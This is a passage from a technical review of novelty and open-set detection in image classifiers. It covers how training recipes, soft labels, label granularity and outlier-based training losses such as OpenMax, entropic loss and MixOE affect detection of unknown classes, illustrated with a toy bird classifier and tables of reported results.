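"Recipe alone" includes everything about a network that helps or harms the average detector, including its accuracy. Accuracy's effect on the average detector could therefore explain at most 9.7% of the variation. The pairing of recipe and detector explains more than twice as much as recipe alone, and its share grows to about a third when the analysis leaves out the novel classes closest to ImageNet's, on which nearly all detectors struggle.

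ReAct can fail when paired with a modern training recipe. In networks trained with the original recipe, the average value of each feature is nearly constant for known images, but lower and more variable for novel ones. ReAct relies on this pattern and cuts off unusually large feature values, which separates the two groups further. Modern recipes change the pattern, so cutting off large values can remove useful information instead.

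Several detectors, including ReAct and SCALE, did best or nearly best on the original network. Researchers usually develop and test detectors on that network, and Krumpl and colleagues suggest that the detectors have become too specialised to it. On this explanation, the detectors have overfitted to a training recipe, rather than the classifier to its classes. More general detectors lost less. One compares statistical patterns in several layers with those of the training images, and its AUROC was on average only 1.7 points lower than on the original network.

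Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found a similar dependence with other networks and smaller datasets. They measured each network's neural collapse, which is how tightly the features of each class bunch around their average. The degree of collapse was related to which detectors did best, even after they adjusted for accuracy on known classes. Detectors that use class averages or the boundaries between classes did better when the features had collapsed more.

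The relationship was regular enough that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier could train a simple model to shortlist detectors from the collapse measurements alone, without any novel images. They built the model with one network design and applied it to another. Compared with always using the best single detector, using the best detector on each shortlist cut the average shortfall from the ideal choice by 55% to 80%. A developer would still have to choose among the several detectors on the shortlist.

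### Wrongly labelled known inputs look novel

Part of the positive correlation could arise without any change in how a network treats novel inputs. Suppose the toy classifier receives a poor photograph of a song thrush and gives it logits of 3.1 for blackbird, 3.0 for song thrush and 1.0 for robin. It wrongly picks blackbird, with only about 49% confidence. A threshold on softmax confidence is likely to reject the photograph, even though song thrush is a known class. When a classifier improves, it makes fewer such mistakes, so fewer known inputs get low scores and AUROC rises.

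Krumpl and colleagues measured this effect by calculating AUROC separately for known inputs with correct and wrong labels. The table shows three detectors, and its last column is the chance that a correctly labelled known input scores higher than a wrongly labelled known input.

| Detector | Correct known inputs vs novel | Wrong known inputs vs novel | Correct vs wrong known inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
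| Softmax confidence | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Distance to nearest training images | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% |
| Patterns across layers (GRAM) | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

Softmax confidence partly detects mistakes, because it separates novel inputs well from known inputs that the network labels correctly, but not from known inputs that it mislabels. GRAM treats both groups of known inputs alike.

Because AUROC is an average over pairs, the overall figure follows directly from the two parts. If A is the closed-set accuracy,

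AUROC = A × AUROC(correct vs novel) + (1 − A) × AUROC(wrong vs novel).

With the softmax figures, raising accuracy from 60% to 90% raises AUROC from 81.5% to 88.4%, even though neither of the two parts changes. Networks that differed only in accuracy would show a perfect correlation between accuracy and AUROC. The near-perfect correlations within the ResNet family could therefore come partly from better labelling of known images, although the two parts also vary between real networks.

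The effect is not the whole explanation. Krumpl and colleagues found the same rise and slight fall among correctly labelled inputs alone and among wrongly labelled inputs alone. Networks and detectors that did well on one group usually did well on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.87. In the label-noise study, by contrast, the correctly labelled inputs produced nearly all of the trend.

Cen, Luan and colleagues (2023) found the same confusion in *The Devil is in the Wrongly-classified Samples*, which studies unified open-set recognition. In this task, a system should reject both novel inputs and known inputs that it would label wrongly. The same methods scored much better on this task than on ordinary open-set recognition, because wrongly labelled known inputs had levels of uncertainty very close to those of novel inputs and far from those of correctly labelled known inputs.

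Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. A bird survey that needs reliable species records benefits from rejecting a song thrush that the classifier would have called a blackbird, and softmax confidence does that well. Someone looking for species missing from the list would have to sort through poor photographs of common birds, and would be better off with a detector like GRAM.

### Why label smoothing and mixup can hurt

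Label smoothing and mixup both replace the usual training target, 100% for the correct class and 0% for the rest, with a softer one. Both methods usually make classifiers more accurate, but different studies have found opposite effects on novelty detection.

Label smoothing takes a small share ε of the target and spreads it evenly over all C classes. The correct class gets 1 − ε + ε/C and every other class gets ε/C. In the toy example with three birds and ε = 0.1, the target for a blackbird is 93.3% blackbird, 3.3% song thrush and 3.3% robin.

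Under ordinary training, a larger lead for the correct logit always lowers the loss. With smoothing, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the softened target, which happens when the blackbird logit leads the others by log(0.933/0.033), or about 3.3. A larger lead raises the loss, even for a clearer example of a blackbird. Smoothing therefore discourages the very high scores that would otherwise help distinguish familiar inputs from novel ones.

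Mixup blends two training images and their labels in the same proportions:

x̂ = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j and ŷ = λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j,

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.7, a blackbird blended with a robin has a target of 70% blackbird and 30% robin. The ideal lead of the blackbird logit over the robin logit is then only log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A network that sees many such blends learns to give more moderate scores.

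Krumpl and colleagues examined how this affects detection in four of their ResNet-50s. The table shows the share of novel images that each network accepted as known when the threshold let in 95% of known images. The novel images came from iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs. TorchVision 2 combines mixup, CutMix and label smoothing with other techniques.

| Recipe | Accuracy | Novel images accepted, largest logit | Novel images accepted, ReAct |
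|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Mixup | 77.6% | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 77.5% | 88.6% |

Accuracy rises and detection worsens with each step down the table, which looks like strong support for the claim. The cause seems to be the scale and shape of the features. From the original recipe to TorchVision 2, the feature vectors became shorter and less spread out. With TorchVision 2, the share of features close to zero also rose more than a hundredfold. The largest logits fell into a narrower range, so those of known and novel images overlapped more.

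Detectors based on distances or feature statistics held up better than ReAct. The features of the more accurate networks therefore still contained much of the information needed to detect novelty, although the logits had become a poor source of it. This problem is less serious than the one in the overfitting explanation, where training removes the information itself.

Higher accuracy does not have to come with this damage. AugMix has about the same accuracy as mixup but an average AUROC nearly six points higher. RegMixup, which adds mixup to ordinary training as an extra term instead of replacing the unblended images, had an average AUROC of 88.1%, four points higher than plain mixup, though its accuracy was about a point lower.

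How much novelty detection suffers also depends on the test. When Wang and colleagues added mixup to a network trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 95.5% to 95.8%, and the largest logit's average AUROC on six other image collections fell from 94.4% to 86.6%. But on four tests with held-out classes, average AUROC rose slightly, from 90.3% to 90.7%. Wang and colleagues write that mixup harms both kinds of detection, but these averages show harm only on the other image collections. The held-out classes are the better test of whether higher accuracy makes novelty harder to notice. Still, the type of test cannot be the whole explanation, because Krumpl and colleagues also found a slight fall on novel classes close to ImageNet's.

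### Using soft labels to shape the features

Two recent methods use the same techniques at an earlier stage of training, and their papers report better detection. *SpHOR* (Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge, 2025) trains the network in two stages. The first stage learns features without the final classifier. It assigns each class k a direction μ_k and trains the network to turn each image into a vector z of length 1 that points in the direction of its class. An extra loss term keeps the class directions at right angles to one another. The second stage freezes these features and trains an ordinary last layer on them with ordinary labels.

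In the first stage, the loss for one image has two parts:

loss = −(1/τ) Σ_k S_k (z · μ_k) + log Σ_k exp(z · μ_k / τ),

where S_k is the share of class k in the softened label and τ is a constant. The first part, called alignment, pulls the image towards the classes in its label. The second part, called uniformity, pushes it away from the class directions, most strongly from the nearest.

For a clear photograph of a blackbird, the pull towards the blackbird direction is strong and outweighs the push. For an equal blend of all the classes, the pull is towards the average of all the directions. If there are C directions at right angles to each other, this average has a length of only 1/√C, or 0.1 for 100 classes, so the push matters more and the image ends up between the classes.

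Blended images stand in for unknown classes. A blend of blackbird and robin has some features of each, as a new species might, and the network learns to place such images away from the centre of any known class. It may then also place a ring ouzel farther from the blackbirds, but only if the ring ouzel is ambiguous to the network in a similar way.

On a benchmark with held-out types of bird, car and aircraft, SpHOR improved on earlier methods by up to 5.2 points in AUROC and up to 5.1 in a joint measure of labelling and rejection. These gains are for the whole method, which also includes the two-stage training and the class directions set at right angles.

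Label smoothing works differently here from mixup. Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *SmoothOperator* that the labels appear only in the alignment part of the loss in SpHOR and related methods. Smoothing, which they call an "alignment dial", therefore weakens an image's pull towards its own class but leaves the push unchanged. With three classes, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the share of the pull that goes to the correct class from 93.3% to 80%.

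Ordinary label smoothing applies the same smoothing strength to every image. SmoothOperator adjusts the strength for each image according to how clearly its own class stands out from the strongest competing class. A typical blackbird already stands out, so it gets strong smoothing, which weakens the pull towards the other blackbirds and helps prevent overfitting. A blackbird that looks much like a song thrush gets weak smoothing, so that pull stays strong. The known classes become more compact and better separated, which leaves more room between them for novel inputs.

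SmoothOperator changes the training labels. On the same benchmark, adding it to four existing methods generally improved both accuracy and novelty detection, with gains of up to 4.7% in AUROC, the joint measure and closed-set accuracy.

The results probably differ from those of TorchVision 2 partly because the soft labels train different parts of the network. An ordinary recipe uses them to train the last layer directly, which limits the logits that many detectors use. SpHOR and SmoothOperator use them only to shape the features, then train the last layer on ordinary labels, which do not limit its logits in this way. The studies also used different networks, detectors and novel images, so they do not isolate the effect of this difference. A direct test would train two versions of the same network, apply the same smoothing at a different stage in each, and score both with the same detectors.

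## Do finer labels make a model blind to new kinds?

Fine-grained classifiers, which separate similar classes such as bird species or dog breeds, often score poorly on novelty tests. Finer labels could be the cause, but the tests also tend to be harder. A bird classifier usually has to reject other birds, while a classifier of animals and vehicles may only have to reject pictures of house numbers. An experiment has to change the labels and keep the novel inputs the same to show whether finer labels themselves make a model worse at detecting new kinds.

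### The same dogs with coarse and fine labels

Long and colleagues did this with the 126 dog breeds in ImageNet. They picked 100 breeds at random and trained two networks of the same design on them. One network learned the breeds as 100 separate classes. The other learned them as a single class, "dog", along with 99 non-dog classes, so it also had 100 classes. The main test measured how well each network separated the 100 known breeds from the other 26. A second test used 20 new non-dog classes. The table gives the AUROC.

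| Detector | New breeds, merged labels | New breeds, separate labels | New non-dogs, merged labels | New non-dogs, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 51.4% | 74.0% | 81.1% | 95.2% |
| Energy score | 52.2% | 76.2% | 80.7% | 97.8% |
| Distance to nearest training images | 50.3% | 75.4% | 74.7% | 98.0% |

None of the 15 detectors tested exceeded 53% on new breeds when the labels were merged, which is close to guessing, but 14 of them reached at least 69% when the labels were separate. This is the opposite of what we would expect if finer labels made a model blind to new kinds.

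Both networks were trained on the same 100 breeds, but only one had to tell them apart. This fits the theorem that a classifier ignores directions in which its known classes do not differ. In a plot of the features, known and new breeds formed one cluster when the labels were merged, but most of the new breeds fell into the gaps between known ones when the labels were separate.

The results for non-dogs are harder to interpret. The network with separate labels had trained only on dogs, so any other object was unlike all of its training data. The network with merged labels had also trained on 99 other classes, and a new object could resemble one of those. The gap of 14 to 23 points may therefore have little to do with how fine the labels were.

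Long and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment by using the same photographs for both networks. They replaced each of ImageNet's 1,000 labels with its parent category, then trained and tested again. On every collection of test images, the best detector did worse with the coarser labels. Their linear oracle also did worse, which suggests that the features contained less of the useful information. The size of the drop varied between detectors.

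### From species to orders

Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, compared labels at four levels of detail, using photographs from iNaturalist. They trained every network from scratch because a pretrained network might already have seen some of the species that were meant to be new.

They measured how new a species was in "hops", the number of steps up the taxonomy to the first group it shares with a known species. In their bird experiment, which had 745 known species, a new species in a known genus is one hop away. A species from a new genus in a known family is two hops away, one from a new family in a known order is three, and one from a new order of birds is four. Mammals are five hops away, and plants and fungi are seven.

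The table shows how well networks did when their labels matched the level of the test. Accuracy is averaged over classes because some orders contain far more species than others.

| Training labels | Accuracy on those labels | Novel birds in the test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 67.4% | New species, known genus | 68.0% |
| Genus | 71.6% | New genus, known family | 76.0% |
| Family | 71.2% | New family, known order | 77.4% |
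| Order | 75.5% | New order | 73.2% |

The network trained on species labels was more accurate and better at detecting novelty than the matching network in each of the last three rows. It was better than the network trained on orders even at detecting birds from a new order.

When Lang and colleagues converted each predicted species to its order, the species network named orders more accurately than the order network did. Its accuracy in the table is lower, at 67.4% against 75.5%, because each network is scored on its own labels and species are harder to name than orders. Lang and colleagues think the species network's higher accuracy on orders explains its better novelty detection, in line with the correlation that Vaze and colleagues found between the two.

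Fine labels do not always improve accuracy. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) tested networks on sorting images into two broad classes, each made up of four finer ones. Training on the fine labels gave better results with few training images, but training on the broad labels was better with many. Larger networks also gained more from fine labels than smaller ones did. The paper measured accuracy on known classes, not novelty detection, but if Lang and colleagues are right about the cause, the benefit for novelty detection could also shrink or disappear for a small network with plenty of data.

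### When the new class resembles a known one

The Semantic Shift Benchmark, which Vaze and colleagues introduced, tests the effect of similarity between novel and known classes by keeping the classifier and its labels fixed and changing only the novel classes. For birds, it uses a collection in which each photograph is labeled for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Each species has a list of 312 numbers giving the fraction of its photographs that show each attribute. Vaze and colleagues graded each novel species by how closely its list matches that of any known species. They graded aircraft in a similar way.

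For ImageNet, they added up the number of steps in WordNet, a tree of word meanings, from each candidate class to all 1,000 known classes. This is a rougher measure, because a class with one very close relative can still have a large total distance. The table gives the AUROC of the largest logit.

| Dataset | Less similar novel classes | More similar novel classes |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 88.3% | 79.3% |
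| Aircraft | 90.7% | 82.3% |
| ImageNet | 78.7% | 72.8% |

Label granularity cannot explain the drop within a row, since both figures come from the same network. The number of novel classes mattered much less than their similarity to the known classes. Raising the number from 1,000 to 10,000 in the ImageNet test lowered performance by only about 0.6%.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used finer grades of similarity and found a larger effect. It sorted images into eight levels by how far their content was from the nearest ImageNet training image. It measured this distance with CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, after separating the part of CLIP's features that describes the subject from the part that describes the style. For most detectors, AUROC was nearly 40 points higher at the most distant level than at the closest.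 Some of this gap may come from using one network's features to predict which images are hard for another, but the Semantic Shift Benchmark found an effect in the same direction.

A novel class that closely resembles a known one tends to get the known label with high confidence, a problem Lang and colleagues call the "familiarity trap". Their detectors generally did better as the number of hops grew, but performance dropped for plants and fungi, possibly because plants often appear in the background of bird and insect photographs and so look familiar to the network.

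Newer training methods have helped more with the easier novel classes than with the harder ones. The table uses results that Bahavan and colleagues published in October 2026. It compares ordinary training with a combination of SpHOR, their two-stage method, and label smoothing that varies from image to image. Both columns use softmax confidence.

| Novel classes | Ordinary training | SpHOR with variable smoothing | Gain in points |
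|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, less similar | 73.2% | 81.8% | 8.6 |
| Birds, more similar | 68.4% | 72.6% | 4.2 |
| Aircraft, less similar | 76.9% | 84.6% | 7.7 |
| Aircraft, more similar | 75.1% | 77.9% | 2.8 |
| Cars, less similar | 87.5% | 90.9% | 3.4 |
| Cars, more similar | 79.5% | 81.6% | 2.0 |

The gap between less and more similar classes therefore widened on all three datasets, even though detection improved everywhere. But in a large comparison, Bisgin and colleagues found that when known and unknown classes were similar, none of the techniques they tested was a reasonable improvement on a simple softmax threshold.

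### Discouraging the features that relatives share

Lang and colleagues suspected that the familiarity trap comes partly from features that related species have in common. If a network recognises blackbirds mainly by features that all thrushes share, a ring ouzel will get a high blackbird score. They therefore trained a network to name the species while making its features less useful for naming the genus, family or order. The loss was

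L = L_species − λ (L_genus + L_family + L_order + …),

where each term is the usual classification loss at that level and λ sets how strongly training discourages the shared features. Extra classifiers try to name the broader groups from the features, and the earlier layers learn to make them fail. For comparison, Lang and colleagues also trained networks with the opposite aim, adding the broader losses instead of subtracting them. The table shows results for new species in known genera.

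| Training | Bird accuracy | Bird AUROC | Insect accuracy | Insect AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species labels only | 67.4% | 68.0% | 82.9% | 75.3% |
| Shared features encouraged | 66.6% | 69.3% | 82.3% | 76.6% |
| Shared features discouraged | 67.6% | 69.9% | 82.7% | 76.6% |

Lang and colleagues found that discouraging shared features raised AUROC by up to about two points and hardly changed accuracy. It also moved new species away from their closest known relatives, as they intended. But encouraging shared features moved new species closer to those relatives and still raised AUROC, by just as much on insects. The gains are therefore weak evidence that shared features cause a model to mislabel new kinds as known.

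Discouraging shared features also made the network consistently worse at detecting more distant novelty. This result fits the overfitting explanation better than the label experiments do, because a network that concentrated on what separates one species from another became less sensitive to inputs unlike any of them. However, producing this effect required an extra training term. Ordinary training on species labels did not produce it in the comparison with genus, family and order labels.

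### Falling back to a coarser label

A classifier that cannot identify a bird's species may still be able to identify its broader group. For a ring ouzel, "thrush" is correct and more useful than "unknown". *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (2026) describes the goal as assigning each novel input to the most appropriate internal node of a class hierarchy, where an internal node is a group that contains known classes.

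*Fine-grain Inference on Out-of-Distribution Data with Hierarchical Classification* (Linderman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that makes a separate decision at each branch of the hierarchy. It calculates a label's probability by multiplying the probabilities of the decisions that lead to it. Suppose a ring ouzel gets 99% for "bird", 95% for "thrush" given that it is a bird, and 60% for "blackbird" given that it is a thrush. Multiplying these gives 99% for "bird", 94% for "thrush" and 56% for "blackbird". With a threshold of 90%, the classifier stops at "thrush".

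On a version of ImageNet with 100 classes, 17 of them held out as novel, the system gave 73% of novel images the right broader label. It named 74% of known images exactly, down from about 83% when it always had to choose a specific class. Most of the lost accuracy came from stopping too early and giving a broader label, which was often still correct. For novel images, the usual mistake was to name a specific known class. The 73% is probably optimistic for cases like the ring ouzel, because only two of the held-out classes were close relatives of known classes. The other 15 came from large branches that the researchers removed whole.

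*ProHOC* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2025) trains a separate network for each level of the hierarchy. To test whether this was necessary, the paper first compares it with training one network on the finest labels and adding up its probabilities within each group, so that "thrush" gets the total for all known thrushes. The table shows how often each approach put a novel class in the right group when the system was given the level to use.

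| Dataset | Network trained on group labels | Fine-label probabilities added up |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 67.3% | 50.3% |
| Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | 76.5% | 73.6% |
| Objects and animals (from ImageNet) | 70.1% | 68.5% |

Here finer labels did make networks worse at handling new kinds, and much worse on aircraft, but the task was to name the right group, not to notice that the input was new. Wallin and colleagues suggest that networks with coarse labels learn features common to the whole group, such as the ear shape that separates cats from dogs, while a network trained on breeds may rely on fur patterns that a new breed lacks. Comparing the two networks can also help detect new kinds. If the coarse network labels an animal a cat with high confidence and the fine network has low confidence in every breed, the animal may belong to a new breed.

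ProHOC turns this disagreement into a probability. For a bird that the coarse network has labelled a thrush, let q be the total probability that the species network gives to known thrushes. Let H be the entropy of its choice among them, which is zero when it is certain and grows as it becomes less sure. Then

s = H + (1 − q) and P(unknown thrush) = s / (s + q).

Suppose the species network gives 45% to blackbird, 35% to song thrush and 20% to robin, which is not a thrush. Then q is 0.80, H is about 0.69 and s is about 0.89, so the chance of an unknown thrush is about 53%. But if the ring ouzel gets the probabilities from the original toy example, 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, that chance is only about 28%. Blackbird gets 64%, so the system still mislabels the ring ouzel as a blackbird.

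The table shows how often this happens, comparing ProHOC with a network that always picks a specific known class. A novel input counts as correctly placed only if the model chooses exactly the right group at the right level.

| Dataset | Known inputs named correctly, always specific | Known inputs named correctly, ProHOC | Novel inputs placed correctly, ProHOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 84.7% | 78.0% | 22.7% |
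| Plants and animals | 72.4% | 57.7% | 35.6% |
| Objects and animals | 79.7% | 62.5% | 30.3% |

ProHOC's wrong answers are at least closer to the truth. For novel plants and animals, the average distance between the chosen and correct labels fell from 2.23 steps in the hierarchy to 1.10. But accuracy on known species fell by nearly 15 points, so the better choice depends on the user. Someone who needs species records for a survey may prefer the ordinary classifier, while someone deciding which photographs to send to an expert may find a broader label such as "probably a thrush" more useful.

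Fallback also depends on a hierarchy that groups classes by features the classifier can detect. Wallin and colleagues had to rearrange part of an ImageNet hierarchy in which "laptop computer" and "computer keyboard" were nine steps apart. *Learning State-Based Node Representations from a Class Hierarchy* (2025) reports that working down the hierarchy with an independent detector at each branch can perform poorly, and proposes training on the relationships across the whole hierarchy instead. Other researchers train on mixtures of known images and outliers to improve fine-grained detection.

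### What counts as a new kind

In the dog experiment, the network with merged labels was right to accept new breeds, because a new breed of dog is still a dog. Finer labels help a network detect new breeds, but they also require it to reject as novel some breeds that a coarser classifier could correctly accept. A fine-grained classifier can therefore make more false acceptances than a coarse one, even if it is more sensitive to the same differences.

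The labels do not always make clear whether an input belongs to a new class. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) describes a classifier trained only on "dog" and "vehicle". It may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles. It is then unclear whether a cat is a new class or an unusual example of a known one. Vaze and colleagues prefer fine-grained datasets for this reason. If every class is a species of bird, the examples make it fairly clear that a new species should count as a new class.

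A sketch of a dog is new only in style, like a night-time infrared picture of a listed species, so an open-set system should still label it a dog. Yang and colleagues compared images of new classes with artistic versions of known classes, matched for their distance from ImageNet's photographs. Modern detectors responded more strongly to the change of style than to the new classes. In one example, zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich left the predicted label unchanged but lowered the image's ranking by nearly 40% on two detectors.

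Some test sets also label known things as new. Yang and colleagues found one that treated "pastry dough" as novel although "dough" was a known class. Other labels, such as "violin" and "viola", are almost impossible to tell apart in photographs unless the instruments are side by side. To avoid such cases, they spent 20 hours selecting 637 clearly different classes by hand and another six checking the images. On the resulting test, modern detectors were hardly better than softmax confidence at noticing new classes. *In or Out?* (2023), which introduced the NINCO test set, found that many detectors work better than earlier tests suggested once images containing known objects are removed from the "novel" set, because some of the recorded failures had been correct decisions.

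Even careful checking cannot always produce a sharp boundary between known and new kinds. Long and colleagues compare deciding whether an input is novel to the sorites paradox, which asks how many grains of sand one can remove from a heap before it stops being a heap. They propose measuring how far the input is from the known classes instead. This works well for comparing detectors, but a system in use still has to accept or reject each input, so its developer has to choose a cutoff.

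Whether an input counts as a new kind can depend on the purpose of the task as well as on the input's appearance. *Building Machine Learning Challenges for Anomaly Detection in Science* (2025) describes a competition based on two butterfly species, *Heliconius melpomene* and *Heliconius erato*, each with subspecies whose wing patterns can look drastically different. The organisers treat offspring as normal if their parents are from the same subspecies and as anomalies (hybrids) if their parents are from different subspecies, even though both kinds of offspring belong to the same species. Hybrids are rarer and more varied, and some combinations have never been observed. Ruan, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Anomaly Detection for Hybrid Butterfly Subspecies via Probability Filtering* that recognising a hybrid requires knowledge of the parent subspecies.

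The two species have come to resemble each other where their ranges overlap, so the competition also tests whether a detector for hybrids of one species works on the other. Because two butterflies of different species can look more alike than two of the same species, the number of steps between classes in a taxonomy is a limited measure of visual similarity. A hybrid of two *Heliconius melpomene* subspecies is still *Heliconius melpomene*, so a classifier with species labels can label it correctly, but one trained only on the parent subspecies has no correct label for it.

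## Teaching a classifier to answer "none of these", and what it costs

Post-hoc detectors such as COSTARR work with a network trained only to separate its known classes. A developer can instead build rejection into the classifier by adding an "unknown" output or by training the network to give low-confidence predictions for inputs outside the known classes. Most such methods need stand-in unknowns, which are real or artificial training examples that belong to none of the known classes. These methods work well only if what the network learns from the stand-ins carries over to the unknown classes that appear in use.

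### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult designed OpenMax to replace softmax in a trained network. It needs no stand-ins for unknown classes during training, although some images of other classes help tune its settings. For each known class, OpenMax averages the logits of the training images that the network labels correctly. It then measures each image's distance from that average and fits a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest distances. The fitted curve converts a new input's distance from a class average into a probability that the input is an outlier for that class.

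OpenMax uses this probability to move part of the class's logit to an extra "unknown" class. In the toy example, the ring ouzel had logits of 5 for blackbird, 3 for song thrush and 1 for robin. If its distance from the average blackbird gives an outlier probability of 70%, a simplified version that adjusts only the top class lowers the blackbird logit to 1.5 and moves the other 3.5 to "unknown". Softmax over the four classes then gives 55% for unknown, 33% for song thrush and 7% for blackbird, so the system rejects the bird. But with an outlier probability of 50%, blackbird and unknown would get logits of 2.5 each, and song thrush would have the highest probability, at 43%. The full version adjusts up to ten classes and also rejects inputs whose highest probability is below a threshold.

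Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on a network with 1,000 known classes and an accuracy of about 57%. The test had 50,000 images of known classes, 15,000 of other classes and 15,000 artificial "fooling" images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than the best softmax threshold, or 4.3% of the test images. Half of the images it had to reject were fooling images, on which it did especially well, so the gain on real images of new classes may be smaller.

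Fitting the curve to more of the distances made OpenMax reject more unknown images, but also more known ones. Bendale and Boult say OpenMax is unlikely to reject fine-grained variants of known classes, which would include the ring ouzel. It has little effect on which labels the classifier chooses. When Bisgin and colleagues tested dog breeds without a threshold, accuracy was 69.0% with OpenMax and 67.8% without it.

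### A catch-all class or an even spread

The simplest way to use stand-ins is to give the network one more output, "other", and train it to assign them all to that class. Many object detectors have such a class for the background. Dhamija and colleagues object that this forces the network to give all unknown inputs similar features, however different they look. A ring ouzel and a lorry would need similar features, even though the ring ouzel looks far more like a blackbird than like a lorry.

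Their entropic open-set loss adds no output. It trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when it receives a stand-in:

loss = −log p_c, if x belongs to known class c

loss = −(1/C) Σ_k log p_k, if x is a stand-in

Here C is the number of known classes and p_k is the softmax probability of class k. For known inputs, this is the usual loss. For a stand-in, the loss is lowest when every class gets probability 1/C. If a stand-in gets the toy probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, the loss is 2.14, while an even split gives log 3, or 1.10. If the last layer adds no constants, a feature vector of length zero produces exactly this even split, so the network tends to learn short feature vectors for stand-ins. A second version, the Objectosphere loss, directly penalises long feature vectors for stand-ins and short ones for known inputs.

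Dhamija and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits, using handwritten letters as stand-ins for unknown inputs. In the Devanagari test described earlier, with the threshold set to accept 1% of the characters as digits, the plain softmax network accepted and correctly labelled only 8% of the real digits. That share rose to 75% with a catch-all class and 96% with the entropic loss. The entropic loss also reduced the average length of the features from 32 to 1.5 for unknown inputs and from 95 to 50 for digits.

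The stand-ins resembled the unknown characters, since both were handwriting. When Dhamija and colleagues used photographs of animals and vehicles as stand-ins, the network was not protected against letters, although using letters as stand-ins did protect it against the photographs. Stand-ins therefore seem to work best when they are close to the known classes, but van den Bergh and colleagues found that such training can also shrink the features of similar known classes.

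### When real unknowns differ from the stand-ins

Bisgin and colleagues tested these losses on photographs from ImageNet. In one test, the known classes were breeds of hunting dog, the stand-ins were other breeds of hunting dog, and the real unknowns were other four-legged animals. The table gives closed-set accuracy and AUROC. The stand-in column uses new photographs of the stand-in breeds.

| Training | Accuracy | Stand-in breeds, softmax confidence | Real unknowns, softmax confidence | Real unknowns, largest logit |
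|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.3% | 70.2% | 77.3% | 85.2% |
| Catch-all class | 65.6% | 86.5% | 76.2% | 82.1% |
| Entropic loss | 66.4% | 91.8% | 81.8% | 82.9% |

The ordinary network rejected the other animals more easily than the stand-in breeds, as we would expect, since the other animals look less like the known dogs. Training with stand-ins reversed this. Both methods made the network much better at rejecting the stand-in breeds, but the catch-all class did not improve rejection of the real unknowns. The entropic loss made softmax confidence better at detecting them, but an ordinary network scored by its largest logit did better and was also more accurate. None of the 15 combinations of training and detector had a higher AUROC on the real unknowns than this one.

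In an easier test, where the known classes were dog breeds and the real unknowns were things such as vehicles and food, the entropic loss helped. It raised the largest logit's AUROC from 96.9% to 97.9% and accuracy from 67.8% to 68.4%. At a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, combining it with OpenMax raised the share of dogs accepted and correctly labelled from 28% to 36%. A developer who knows which irrelevant inputs a system will receive can gain a lot from training on them. Bisgin and colleagues recommend the entropic loss for that case and say that developers need other solutions when they can't predict the unknowns.

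### Outlier Exposure and mixed outliers

Outlier Exposure uses the same penalty as the entropic loss, multiplied by a weight β, but usually takes its stand-ins from a large and varied collection of unrelated images. The variety is meant to make up for not knowing what new inputs will appear. Wang and colleagues found that the method did best on small benchmarks but poorly on large ones built from ImageNet. It is probably harder to find outliers that surround all the known classes when there are 1,000 of them.

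Fine-grained classes cause a similar problem. In *Mixture Outlier Exposure* (2021), Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues trained classifiers on types of aircraft, car, butterfly and bird, with 90 to 200 known classes each, and held out other types of each as novel classes. Their outliers came from nearly two million web images, after they removed any related to the four subjects. They set the threshold to accept 95% of known images and measured the share of novel images rejected. Compared with an ordinary network, Outlier Exposure rejected 5 to 29 percentage points more images of unrelated things, such as cars shown to a bird classifier, but slightly fewer images from the held-out classes.

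A plot of the features suggested why. The outliers surrounded the region where unrelated images fell, but they did not cover the areas close to the known classes, where many new birds or aircraft lay. MixOE, the method the paper proposes, fills this gap by blending known images with outliers:

x̃ = mix(x_in, x_out, λ) and ỹ = λ y_in + (1 − λ) U,

where U gives every known class the same probability. Suppose λ is 0.7, so that a training image is 70% blackbird and 30% teapot. In the toy classifier, the target is then 80% blackbird and 10% for each of the other two birds. As the share of blackbird falls, the target moves smoothly towards an even split. The network should therefore learn to lose confidence gradually as an image moves away from the known classes.

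The table shows percentage-point changes relative to ordinary training. The MixOE figures are for the version that pastes part of one image into another.

| Dataset | Held-out classes rejected, Outlier Exposure | Held-out classes rejected, MixOE | Accuracy, Outlier Exposure | Accuracy, MixOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | −1.3 | +8.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Cars | −3.6 | +12.8 | −0.2 | +1.1 |
| Butterflies | −1.8 | +7.4 | −0.9 | +1.2 |
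| Birds | −1.0 | +4.3 | +0.3 | +1.4 |

MixOE improved both novelty detection and accuracy on all four datasets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that blends close to the known classes act as extra training images, which help when a class has only a few dozen photographs. But novelty detection on birds was poor to begin with, and even with MixOE the classifier accepted about 73% of photographs of new species as known at this threshold.

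How a developer combines the images and targets also matters. When Zhang and colleagues used ordinary mixup alongside Outlier Exposure, accuracy fell by up to 10% and detection was sometimes worse than with no outliers. They attribute this to the two methods setting different training targets for images with similar features.

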